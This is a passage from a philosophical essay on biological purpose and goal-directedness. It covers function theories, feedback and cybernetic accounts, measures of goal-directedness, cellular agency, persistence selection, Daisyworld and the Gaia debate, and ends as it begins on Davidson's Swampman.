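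Mossio and Saborido replied in the same year that closure is a pattern of dependence, which we can describe without saying when each thing came into existence. Hens and yolk depend on each other, whichever came first. This is true of the pattern, but it doesn't seem to answer Artiga and Martínez, because whatever explains why a particular yolk exists must have happened before it did.

The objection may be less damaging than it sounds. Today's heart exists partly because it was pumping yesterday, so the account already depended a little on history. Depending on history also doesn't imply depending on selection. If all hens had always made equally good yolk, no hen would have had an advantage, but yolk would still exist today because earlier yolk had fed chicks. However, the account can no longer claim to find every function in the organization of a single living body.

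### Moving things to see whether they survive

We also need to distinguish things that maintain themselves from things that are only parts of something that does. Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment to identify candidates for having goals. They ask whether a thing, if moved to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment, could still keep itself going and, where this applies, reproduce. If it couldn't, any goal probably belongs to the larger thing it came from.

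| What we move | What would happen | Is it a candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene, within the nucleus | The cell would generally not copy it, because copying has to start at special sites in the DNA | No |
| An organ, within the body | It would usually die unless somebody reconnected it to the blood supply and other systems | Usually not |
| A cell | A free-living cell would survive and divide in its watery surroundings; many body cells would survive for a time elsewhere in the body, but a long motor neuron would not last | Often |
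| A honeybee colony | It would carry on, as colonies do when beekeepers move their hives | Yes |

Whether something is a candidate depends on what we take its environment to be. A human chromosome contains sites where copying can start, so the cell could copy it if we moved it elsewhere in the nucleus, but not if we moved it outside the nucleus. It is therefore a candidate relative to the nucleus but not relative to the whole cell. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Some carry the instructions for the proteins this requires. Others rely on proteins from the first kind, so they are candidates only in cells where those proteins are present.

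Organoids raise the same difficulty. Scientists grow these miniature organ-like structures from stem cells, and they can survive outside a body. Bourrat and Barron reply that an organoid placed at random in a laboratory would almost certainly die. But it might do well anywhere in its culture dish, so the answer depends on whether we choose the dish or the laboratory as its surroundings. They prefer the surroundings with which a thing normally interacts, and admit that any such choice is partly arbitrary.

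This doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion. Once we have chosen an environment, a motor neuron will either survive there or not. But the test gives no reason to stop at living things. A burning branch dropped almost anywhere in a dry forest would keep burning and start more fires, so it would pass the test too. Bourrat and Barron avoid this case only by limiting their discussion to biology.

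Oddly, a bee colony passes this test much more clearly than a single worker does. A worker alone among flowers could feed herself for a while, but she would soon die, and she could not found a new colony. If self-maintenance gives a system its ends, then a worker who eats another worker's eggs may be serving the colony's end more than her own.

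## The view that goals show in present behaviour

On the last of the five views, having a goal consists in behaving as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on because the room is too cold and off again once the room is warm enough. We need to know only what a system does when something moves it away from an end state, not where it came from or what keeps it in existence. If a goal required either a history of selection or self-maintenance, a thermostat could not have one, because it has no ancestors that natural selection favoured and would last just as long in a cold room as in a warm one.

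### Steering by error

This view grew out of weapons research during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback.

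In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study both animals and machines by their inputs and outputs, ignoring their internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A clock was designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands do not move towards a final position. A gun also has a use but no goal of its own, since it fires equally well at random. A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship does have a goal, which is to reach the ship.

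The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. A simpler example is a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling. Every ten minutes it measures the error, the difference between the room's temperature and the 20°C on the dial, and shifts the temperature toward 20°C by *k* times that error. Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. If the room starts four degrees too cold and *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks to two degrees, then one, then a half. If somebody opens a window and the error grows, the thermostat corrects it in the same way.

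Feedback can also increase the error. If *k* is 2.5, the room goes from four degrees too cold to six degrees too warm, then nine degrees too cold. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed similar growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

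Some purposeful behaviour involves no correction along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues still counted the strike as purposeful because they required only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some time, and the snake sees the frog before it strikes.

The idea still has supporters among physiologists. Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, hold that we can discover an organism's goals by observing its behaviour, and they apply this to the immune system. When an unfamiliar microbe invades, certain immune cells begin to mutate the genes for their antibodies up to a million times faster than normal. The mutations are random but concentrated in the part of the gene that determines what the antibody binds to. Cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply, and the others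 die. Noble and Noble call this a goal-directed process because the body senses the invader, produces variations and responds to how well they work. The example shows that individual steps towards a goal can be random as long as something selects among the results.

### Nagel's conditions and the marble

Ernest Nagel gave the most careful philosophical account of this view. He thought a goal-directed system must have plasticity, meaning that it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Its parts must also adjust to compensate for disturbances, so that it returns to that end. Nagel called this "persistence", as McShea does, but "recovery" is a better word here, since a pebble persists without recovering from anything. One of Nagel's examples was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%.

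A marble in a bowl seems to meet both conditions. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if we push it away. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, so he added a condition called "orthogonality", which Okasha describes as somewhat obscure. Roughly, the parts that do the correcting must be able to vary independently of what they correct. The kidneys normally remove more water when the blood is too dilute, but a diseased kidney may not, so the state of the blood does not determine the response by itself. In the marble's case, its position on the slope already determines the force that pulls it back.

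It is hard to find a reading of this condition that gives Nagel the answers he wanted. It might mean that somebody could remove the correcting part and leave the rest unchanged. The marble then fails and the thermostat passes, because we can cut the wire to the heater. But a mountain lake passes too. When heavy rain raises its level, more water runs out over the lip and the level falls back. We could stop this by damming the outlet. Suppose instead that the condition excludes any response already fixed by the state it corrects. That excludes the lake, since the shape of the outlet and the water level together fix the outflow. But the wiring and the room temperature together fix what the thermostat does, so it seems to be excluded too.

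Nagel objected to Mayr that we can tell a process is goal-directed without seeing the program that supposedly controls it. This was his reason for looking at behaviour. Okasha replies that the objection confuses how we recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it goal-directed. A doctor can recognise measles from the rash, for example, but the disease is the infection that causes the rash.

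### Too many goals, and goals that aren't there

Even if we could exclude the marble, we would still have to say which goal a system is directed at. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C also keeps the butter in it soft and its own sensor at 20°C. Experiments can separate some of these effects. If we put a hot lamp beside the sensor, the room will go cold, which suggests that the thermostat is regulating the sensor's temperature rather than the room's. But in the immune system, binding to the invader, clearing the infection and protecting the body nearly always happen together, and it isn't obvious which of them an experiment would identify as the goal.

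Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that the answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. She describes behaviour as goal-directed when many possible starting states lead to few final ones. If a ball is equally likely to start in any of eight places and always ends up in the same one, our uncertainty about its position falls from three bits to zero. The laws of physics never destroy information about the starting state, so that information must have gone somewhere else.

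Samengo's example is a gas in two connected chambers. A demon, taken from a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, opens a door whenever a molecule approaches from the right, until all the gas is on the left. The gas seems to have the goal of shrinking if we look at it alone, but once we include the demon, whose memory records where each molecule came from, the uncertainty has not fallen and there is no goal-directed behaviour to explain. The same is true of the marble, because the slight warming of the bowl preserves a trace of where it started. Samengo accepts that any fall in uncertainty allows an observer to ascribe a goal, so her test is very permissive.

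Other goals are never reached, or could not be. Lee and McShea (2020) recount in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. The Grail did not exist, so signals from it cannot have guided the people searching for it. A salmon whose home stream has dried up is in much the same position. Douglas Ehring raised a related problem for Nagel in 1984. If a system must be able to reach its goal, nobody can have an impossible goal.

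A supporter of the feedback view could answer that the signals need not come from the goal. If we set a thermostat to 40°C in a house that the boiler can't heat above 25°C, the boiler will run all night and the thermostat will keep registering an error. Its goal is the setting on the dial, which exists whether or not the room ever gets that hot. This answer seems right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that behaviour is all that matters, because we couldn't distinguish a thermostat set to 40°C from one set to 30°C by observing the room alone.

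Okasha draws the same lesson from these failures. He thinks no version of Nagel's approach has at once excluded the marble, identified a single goal and allowed for goals that are missed or absent, which is one of his reasons for preferring an inner representation of the goal. He adds that recovery and plasticity fit much human behaviour poorly. People get distracted, change their minds and give up, and we still say that they were trying to do something, presumably because they had it in mind.

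### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock propose a "field theory", in which a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger structure that surrounds it, which they call a field.

In an embryo, for example, some cells release a chemical that spreads through the tissue and is most concentrated near its source. A migrating cell detects which side of it has the higher concentration and crawls that way. If something pushes the cell off course, it is still inside the gradient, and the difference in concentration at its new position directs it back towards the source. The cell has plasticity and recovers from disturbances because the gradient covers nearly everywhere it might start or stray. Similarly, a torpedo travels through a field of sound that surrounds the ship. In his summary at Duke University, McShea stresses that the explanation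 relies on something large in space and not on anything in the future.

An obvious objection is that a dead cell in the same gradient goes nowhere. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) accepts this point in discussing a beetle that moves away from a dung pile, steering by the polarized light of the sky. The beetle could not do this without its eyes, nerves and muscles. Field theorists consider such mechanisms necessary but don't think they supply the direction. It may be partly a matter of emphasis whether we say that the light directs the beetle or that the beetle uses the light. But two kinds of beetle could use the same light to walk in opposite directions, and the difference between their goals would then have to be in the beetles.

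Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to García-Valdecasas (2025) in *Living systems are targeted*, is that the theory is too permissive to make sense of purpose in biology. The objection is understandable, since a bowl surrounds a marble and returns it to the bottom from every side, and a valley does the same for a river. Field theorists intend their account to cover non-living things, so they could accept the marble as a very simple case. But then the theory doesn't explain what a cell has that a marble lacks, which is what most people who ask about purpose in biology want to know.

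### Measuring how goal-directed something is

Lee and McShea decided to stop looking for a definition and measure the two properties instead. For recovery, they count how often a thing moves towards its goal and subtract what would happen by chance:

recovery = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Here *G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the proportion that would be towards the goal if the thing moved at random. Something that moves at random along a line scores 0, and something that always moves towards the goal scores 1. Plasticity is 1/*S*, where *S* is the average increase in path length for each extra unit of starting distance. Something that goes straight to the goal has a plasticity of 1. If it travels two extra centimetres for each extra centimetre of starting distance, its plasticity is 0.5.

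Lee and McShea applied these measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria swim in straight runs and turn at random between them, but the runs last longer when the concentration is rising. They also tested one person, who had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger along a grid. He did this 40 times and could usually feel the heat from about ten centimetres away.

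| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovery** | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.08 to 0.47, at up to about 30 cm |
| **Plasticity** | 0.714 and 0.502, for two different finishing lines | 0.176 |

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria scored low on recovery and high on plasticity and the person did the reverse. The conclusion about degree seems safe because, for example, the person's moves were much better directed once he could feel the heat.

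The evidence for independence is weaker. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacteria with the person, because the two tasks were so different. The bacteria's scores are also hard to reconcile. A recovery of 0.04 means that about 52 moves in every 100 were towards the chemical. If all the moves were the same length, a bacterium would have to make about 25 of them to get one move's length closer, and its plasticity would be nearer 0.04 than 0.7. Longer runs in the right direction could explain some of the gap. But the plasticity figures include only bacteria that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them, which probably excluded most of those that wandered. Lee and McShea mention this selection but doubt that it biased the result.

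As Lee and McShea say, we also can't use the measures to tell whether something has a goal. The marble, for example, would score a perfect one on both if it rolled slowly down through thick oil. We have to decide what the goal is before we can measure anything. In the bacterial experiment, the finishing lines were arbitrary lines across the channel that meant nothing to the bacteria. Computer scientists have proposed more formal measures, but these simple ones may be enough for comparing things we already agree are goal-directed.

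### Cells and tissues as agents

The biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher David Resnik think that biologists should go much further in looking for goals, and they defend this view in a two-part article. Part One reviews the debate about purpose and describes experiments on how cells build bodies. In Part Two (Levin and Resnik, 2026, *Mind Everywhere*), they argue that groups of cells pursue goals and have a simple form of intelligence. Following William James, they define intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means.

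They require only recovery and plasticity for the lowest degree of intelligence, so a thermostat has some intelligence, unlike a lump of granite. For higher degrees, they list more than twenty other abilities, from learning and planning to moral judgment. They don't claim that cells are conscious or have goals in the way people do.

Levin and Resnik define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and a goal as something that an agent promotes. They avoid circularity by saying that a goal exists whenever the methods we use on goal-directed systems, such as control theory and the study of behaviour, give us good prediction and control. They want to find out by experiment where tissues belong on a scale that runs from clocks, which we can mend only by physically altering them, to dogs, which we can train, and people, with whom we can argue. They think we can change what a tissue builds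 by changing the information it stores, partly in patterns of voltage across its cells, without directing each cell.

This brings them close to Dennett. They call the detection of agents "observer-dependent" and say it relies on the observer's skill. But they also insist that the observer has to interfere with the system and see how it copes, because nobody can detect an agent just by watching. Nagel's conditions would lead us to do the same.

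### Extra eyes and regrown legs

Levin and Resnik point to two experiments in which a small intervention had a large result. Pai and colleagues prompted cells to produce an eye, and Murugan and colleagues got frogs to regrow a leg over a year and a half by treating them for only the first 24 hours.

Levin and Resnik emphasise how little the experimenters had to do. The experimenters did not specify how to make a lens or where to put a nerve. Levin and Resnik take large results from little effort as a sign that we are dealing with a system at the right level, and they think that in these cases the cells did the rest by solving problems for themselves.

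The experiments show that a simple intervention can trigger the growth of a complicated structure, but a small cause can have a large and orderly effect without any goal. Pressing one button on a jukebox produces a whole song because the machinery for playing it is already in place, and a jukebox that skips a verse does not correct the mistake.

Other cases that Levin and Resnik describe are better evidence of a goal, because when something interferes, the cells compensate and reach the usual result by different means. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have much larger cells, but their bodies come out the normal size and shape. Several cells normally work together to form a kidney tubule, but in these newts a single very large cell can bend round on itself to form one. Flatworms placed in a barium solution lose their heads, because barium blocks the movement of potassium that their cells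 depend on. They then grow new heads that tolerate barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik extend the approach to xenobots, small living constructs made from frog cells.

### What the vocabulary adds

We can describe all these results without mentioning goals or intelligence, and Levin and Resnik agree that there will always be a physical mechanism. But they argue that knowing the mechanisms wasn't enough to discover these abilities, and that researchers found them by treating tissues as problem-solvers, even if biologists can work out the chemistry afterwards.

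DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, are unconvinced by this general way of thinking. They address a claim some people have made in evolutionary biology, that the agency of organisms cannot be explained by physiology, development or natural selection. They call this idea theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology, and in their subtitle they call agency "a concept without a research program". James DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used for human behaviour, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

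In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that the critics of biological agency "tilted at a broad target". He agrees that anyone who says mechanism or selection can't explain agency should have to meet a high standard of proof. Levin and Resnik don't say this, so that part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. They also explicitly deny that cells need to be self-aware. The criticism that agency has no research programme is more relevant, because their whole case rests on having one.

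The experiments are some evidence that treating cells as agents helps researchers make discoveries, since Levin's group thought in these terms and found surprising things. But it is hard to know whether they needed to think this way to find them. Embryologists were moving, removing and rearranging tissues to see how embryos would cope long before anyone proposed treating cells as agents, and the work on newts with oversized cells dates from the 1940s. A useful way of thinking can also be wrong about what it describes, as Bourrat and Barron argue of Dawkins's talk of selfish genes. This would probably not trouble Levin and Resnik, because for them a goal exists wherever treating a system as goal-directed gives us good prediction and control. For anyone who thinks a goal requires more than that, the newt's kidney is more persuasive than the extra eye, because the cells still made a tube when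 they could no longer make one in the usual way.

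## Whether survival without reproduction can produce purpose

The hard stones left on a beach after the soft ones have worn away have no ancestors, unlike a newt or its cells. Someone who thinks that we read purpose into whatever has lasted can treat the newt and the stones alike. But someone who thinks that natural selection creates purposes has to decide whether the stones went through a weak form of selection or something else. The same question arises for the Earth, where life has lasted about four billion years even though planets do not reproduce.

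### What copying adds

Suppose a structure needs twenty improvements, each with a one in ten chance of appearing in any trial. The chance of getting all twenty in a single trial is 1 in 10²⁰. But if each improvement is kept and copied, so that the next trial starts from there, each takes about ten trials and all twenty take about 200.

This model assumes that every improvement is useful by itself, that none spoils the others, and that none is ever lost. Keeping improvements one at a time would not help produce a structure that did nothing until all twenty parts were in place. A one-in-ten chance of each improvement is also generous, but accumulation would still be far faster if the chance were one in a million. Getting all twenty would then take about 20 million trials, while the odds of getting them all at once would be 1 in 10¹²⁰.

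A single structure that kept every improvement and never broke would also be finished after about 200 trials, without any copying. Copying matters because structures can break, and copies preserve an improvement after the original is gone. Suppose a structure has a 10% chance of breaking in each period and, if it survives, a 10% chance of gaining an improvement. It has about a 47% chance of gaining the next improvement before it breaks. To collect all twenty, it has to succeed twenty times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 3 million. The odds are better if the improvements make it harder to break, but it still loses everything it has gained when it breaks.

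Copying also gives the next improvement more places to appear. If one structure in a thousand gains an improvement but cannot copy itself, only that structure can add a second improvement to the first. If it can copy itself and its copies replace the others, any of the thousand can add the second improvement. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, concludes from this that things that persist without reproducing have practically no chance of developing anything as complex as a heart or an eye.

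### Is sorting by survival a kind of natural selection?

Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for evolution by natural selection are variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Stones have no offspring, but Bourrat thinks we can relax the conditions to include them. An animal that has one identical offspring and survives contributes as much to the next generation as one that has two and dies. So survival can count towards fitness, and a stone's resemblance to its earlier self can stand in for heredity.

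The biologist Leigh Van Valen had already made a similar claim about granite in 1989. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay while its quartz grains survive and collect along the shore. Van Valen called this natural selection, and even described it as creative because it makes beaches. Peter Godfrey-Smith allows that one can describe such cases in partly Darwinian terms but calls this "a very artificial extension of the theory". He also calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", because a collection whose members don't reproduce can only shrink.

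Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, quote this last remark but agree with Bourrat on the main point. If some members of a collection acquire chance changes that help them last, those members will make up a larger share of the collection later because of the changes' effects. Hermida and Okasha think this is enough for natural selection.

The disagreement seems to be partly about how broadly to apply a term. Sorting can explain why most of the stones left on a beach are hard, and this explanation fits Wright's formula, since the stones are there because their hardness resists the waves. But the hard stones existed before the waves began to sort them. Selection with copying can also help explain how hearts came to exist, because it made each small improvement in a pump common enough for the next one to build on it.

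### Hard stones and clay crystals

In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) holds that a trait's function is whatever it does that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than others in a population. Neurons don't copy themselves, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he thinks this gives them new functions. Similarly, a baby's piercing cry can acquire the function of getting its father's attention if the baby keeps using it because it works. Few people would say that a stone malfunctions when it wears away. Restricting functions to things that make copies is the obvious way to avoid saying so, but Garson considers that restriction arbitrary.

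Garson excludes the stones by the way he defines a population. At first he required only that its members affect one another's chances of lasting, which stones scattered on a beach do not. Critics then suggested stones that do, such as a pile in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones (Karen Neander), a rockfall (Peter Schulte) and a rock tumbler (Brandon Conley). Garson now requires the members to affect one another through their use of a common resource, as when one mouse eats the food that another was running towards. This excludes stones in a tumbler, which harm one another without using anything up. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it also harms the others, but Garson doesn't regard that as competition.

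The new condition may exclude too much. Two strains of bacteria with unlimited food have no effect on each other's ability to feed, so digesting sugar faster would apparently have no function until the sugar ran short. Yet Lewontin used such a case as an example of natural selection. The condition may also admit too much. Flat pebbles might slide into a sheltered hollow and leave no room for round ones. The hollow is a limited resource, so their flatness would seem to have the function of getting them into it. Garson could reply that pebbles occupy the hollow without using it, but it is hard to define "using" without mentioning purpose.

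In 1991 the philosopher Mark Bedau raised a problem for the view that purpose comes from copying. Clay crystals grow in layers that can repeat the irregularities of the layer below, and fragments can start new crystals. Bedau argued that clay crystals could undergo a form of natural selection. But if a crystal fails to split, nothing has gone wrong with it. Garson uses this case to show that the traditional theory also needs a condition about populations. His own condition doesn't obviously exclude the crystals, though, because crystals growing in the same water draw on the same dissolved minerals. Perhaps functions also require something that crystals lack, such as a body for the trait to help maintain.

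Bourrat would accept that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, though he considers this function uninteresting. He suggests measuring degrees of function by how much selection has changed a population, and he expects stones to score low. But the durable structures in the earlier example took over their collection in a few periods, much faster than a variant with a 1% advantage would spread. To give stones a low score, his measure would need to count improvements that build on one another, not just how quickly a collection changes.

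Frédéric Bouchard goes further than either of them. He measures fitness by persistence and denies that natural selection needs a population at all. In his work with Antoine Dussault on ecosystems, a part's function depends on what it contributes to future fitness, not on its past. This makes it easy to give functions to the parts of a forest that has no rivals. It also seems to give a function to the stone's hardness, which will help the stone last, unless we limit the account to living systems from the start.

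### Daisyworld

In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things keep the Earth habitable by regulating its environment. Life does affect the air, the oceans and the climate, and the Earth has remained habitable although the sun has grown steadily brighter. Critics, including the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle in 1981, doubted that natural selection could have produced such regulation, because selection favours organisms that leave more offspring than their neighbours, whether or not they are good for the planet.

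According to Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), in *Daisyworld*, Lovelock invented the model of that name to show that a planet could regulate itself without any foresight by its organisms. The full version, by Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, describes an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. It works as follows:

1. A daisy's growth rate depends on the local temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius, and equals 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)². This gives a curve with a peak of 1 at 22.5°C that falls to zero at 5°C and 40°C.
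2. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. These proportions are their albedos. The black daisies are therefore warmer than their surroundings and the white ones cooler.
3. Each colour spreads at its growth rate multiplied by the share of the ground that is still bare, and dies off at a rate of 0.3.
4. The two colours share the same bare ground and the same death rate, so both can hold steady only if they grow equally fast. Since the curve is symmetrical, the black daisies must then be as far above 22.5°C as the white ones are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, the black daisies settle at about 27.5°C and the white ones at about 17.5°C.

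If the sun brightens, daisies of both colours warm up, which helps the white ones and harms the black ones. The white daisies spread and reflect more light until both local temperatures are back where they were. The planet's average temperature even falls slightly, because more of it is now white. Beyond a certain brightness the white daisies can no longer compensate, and everything dies.

Watson and Lovelock point out that nothing in Daisyworld serves as a reference temperature, like the setting on a thermostat. A white daisy reflects light because it is white, and it does well or badly depending on the temperature around it. No planet has outlasted or outbred another, so on the selected-effect theory, regulating the temperature is not the function of anything. Someone who looks for goals in present behaviour might disagree, since the temperatures return to the same values after a disturbance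 and from many starting points. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom from many starting points, so that person would have to consider whether the marble has a goal too.

Watson and Lovelock also let white clouds form over the black daisies, so that both colours cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still steadied the temperature, because daisies of any colour slow their own growth when they push the temperature too far.

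Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, reports the objection that the model's assumptions guarantee its success. The model assumes that whichever colour of daisy benefits from a change in temperature also reverses that change. If white daisies grew best in colder conditions than black ones, they would cool the planet, benefit from the cooling and cool it further. Limits on growth could stop this before everything froze. But Boyle argues that if such limits always prevent life from destroying itself, we don't need Gaia to explain why life has survived. Watson and Lovelock themselves warned that they were not modelling the Earth.

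### We could only be on a planet that lasted

The weak anthropic principle undermines the Earth's long record of habitability as evidence of regulation. Suppose every living planet has an even chance of losing all its life in each period of 400 million years. About one in a thousand would still have life after four billion years. If observers take that long to evolve, all of them will look back on an unbroken history of life, even if nothing regulated their planets.

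This doesn't show that the Earth was merely lucky. If one living planet in a thousand had regulation good enough to guarantee survival, about half of the survivors would be regulated. To judge the Earth's case, we would need to know how common regulation was at the start.

Boyle compares asking why the Earth stayed habitable to asking "why do I always see roads when I go driving?" He adds that we can still ask how the Earth differs from a planet that did not stay habitable, just as a driver can still ask how people build roads. Some evidence suggests that luck kept the Earth habitable. In Boyle's account, the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell argues against Gaia partly on the grounds that ice covered most of the planet more than once and that evolutionary innovations have been at least as likely to hinder life as to help it.

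### Doolittle's three routes to a Darwinian Gaia

Doolittle has since become more sympathetic to Gaia. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, still thinks that it fails Lewontin's conditions as they stand. Even an ordinary ecosystem has what Godfrey-Smith calls "too many parents", because its members come from many earlier ecosystems and it need not resemble any of them in particular. Doolittle suggests three ways round the problem:

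- We could let differences in survival count as well as differences in reproduction.
- We could treat the spread of parts within a larger whole as a form of reproduction. The whole might be everything descended from one ancestor, and the parts its separate branches.
- We could adopt the gene's point of view, as Richard Dawkins does, and ask whether the activity of a large community helps certain genes to spread.

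Doolittle applies the idea of survival to LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive. LUCA was already a fairly sophisticated cell and presumably had competitors, whose descendants have all died out. He thinks LUCA's descendants probably lasted for a reason, such as their ability to eat one another and exchange genes. These competing lineages would form a population, at least in the distant past. Hermida and Okasha reply that the competitors must have disappeared very early, whereas most of the features Gaia is supposed to explain arose much later.

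Hermida and Okasha think a trait that began as a by-product can still have a function, so they don't object to Gaia just because its regulation began as one. Suppose the animals of some species travel far from home to avoid inbreeding. Those species will end up with wider ranges, which may protect them from extinction. Hermida and Okasha would then say that the wide range has a function for the species. The case is different if grey squirrels drive red ones to extinction by being better at finding food, because the grey species then lasts longer only as a result of competition between individual squirrels.

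Their main objection is that a function at the level of the biosphere requires selection among biospheres, and we know of only one. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If every child in a class is good at music, perhaps each has had excellent lessons, or perhaps the school admits only children who pass a music exam. The lessons would explain how each child became musical, while the exam would explain why the class contains these children and not others. Natural selection works like the exam, whereas the history of a single biosphere that changed and survived is more like the lessons.

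Lenton's explanation doesn't rely on selection among biospheres. He compares the biosphere to a particle that moves at random between connected boxes of different sizes. The particle is likely to spend most of its time in the largest box, because that box has the most places for it to be. Likewise, a large and diverse biosphere can take more forms than a small one. In simulations, such biospheres are also harder to disrupt, so upheavals tend to become rarer. This trend requires the system to keep something from its earlier states through each upheaval. The process could explain how a single lasting thing becomes more stable without making copies of itself. But Boyle asks why none of the upheavals ended all life, and doubts that diversity generally produces stability.

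The gene's point of view leads to Doolittle's slogan "It's the song, not the singer". The nitrogen cycle, for example, supports any microbe that can carry out one of its steps. Different microbes can take over the same step, so the cycle (the song) continues even when the microbes (the singers) change. Since there are many such cycles, some might outlast others because of what they do. But cycles overlap, and it isn't clear where one ends and the next begins. If we avoid this problem by treating them all as one unit, we again have a population of one, with no others for it to outlast.

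### A simulated contest between two cycles

Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, tried to show how one cycle could displace another. They simulated a nutrient that occurs in three forms and four species that convert one form into another. Some members of each species carry out its conversion and others don't, and each species can have up to 1,000 members. There are two ways of recycling the nutrient:

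| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| **AB** | Species A turns form 1 into form 2, and B turns it back into form 1 |
| **CDB** | C turns form 1 into form 3, D turns that into form 2, and B turns it back into form 1 |

The two routes share a species, so their internal chemistry doesn't cleanly separate them, and Boyle and colleagues instead distinguish them by their effects on the climate. Waste products from A and B react and gradually use up a reservoir. Once it is empty, the climate changes abruptly in a way that harms C, as might happen if a frozen store of greenhouse gas suddenly escaped. This breaks the CDB route and leaves AB in control.

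The outcome depends on timing. AB displaced CDB in a run where the climate system changed ten times more slowly than the biology, but not in an otherwise identical run where it changed twenty times more slowly. Boyle and colleagues also ran the model 1,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. AB generally won when its waste products and their effect on C were strong, even though selection within each species favoured the members that did the work just as much in C and D as in A and B.

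Boyle and colleagues built the harm to C into their model, so it shows that one cycle can outlast another through its effect on the climate, but not how often real cycles do. They used a separate model to estimate the chance of the whole sequence of events, and their best guess was about 1 in 20. They think the process is probably limited to rare upheavals, such as the rise of oxygen about 2.3 billion years ago, and they don't claim that it gradually builds complex adaptations.

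It is also unclear whether AB's effect on the climate counts as a function. Both routes use form 1 of the nutrient, but AB doesn't win by using it up. It wins more as an animal might by fouling the pool, which Garson doesn't count as competition. Even if AB has the function of harming C, that is not the function of keeping the planet habitable. The average level of the nutrient fell after AB took over, and Boyle accepts that one cycle displacing another has no clear connection with habitability for life as a whole.

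### What finding would decide the matter?

More evidence about the Earth alone may not be enough. Hermida and Okasha compare our situation to tossing a biased coin once and getting heads. The bias made heads more likely, but the coin might have landed heads without it. Similarly, a biosphere may have a feature that improves its chances and still owe its survival to luck.

A survey of other living planets would help, especially one that included planets where life had died out but left traces. If biospheres with a certain kind of feedback died out less often than similar ones without it, sorting by survival would explain why that feedback was common among the survivors. We could also compare young biospheres with old ones. If sorting were all that happened, some young biospheres should be as stable as the old ones, though a smaller proportion of them. If hardly any were, biospheres probably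 become more stable with age, as Lenton's theory predicts.

Such a survey could show that regulation was common because it had helped biospheres last. Hermida and Okasha would accept this as natural selection, though they note that it would not explain how the Earth acquired its regulation. Someone who thinks that functions require copying would still say that the biosphere had no functions. That objection would no longer apply if life from Earth colonised other planets, the new biospheres resembled ours, and the better regulated ones went on to found more.

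## Whether a system without an evolutionary history can have goals

A biosphere that founded others would eventually have the kind of history that some philosophers require for purpose. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined the opposite case, a working body with no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces him to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This "Swampman" leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to continue writing philosophy.

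Davidson believed that Swampman would have no thoughts because it had never learned anything. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, but she was more concerned with its lack of evolutionary history. The difference matters because Swampman could start learning soon after it appeared but could never gain an evolutionary history.

### Swampman's heart and desires

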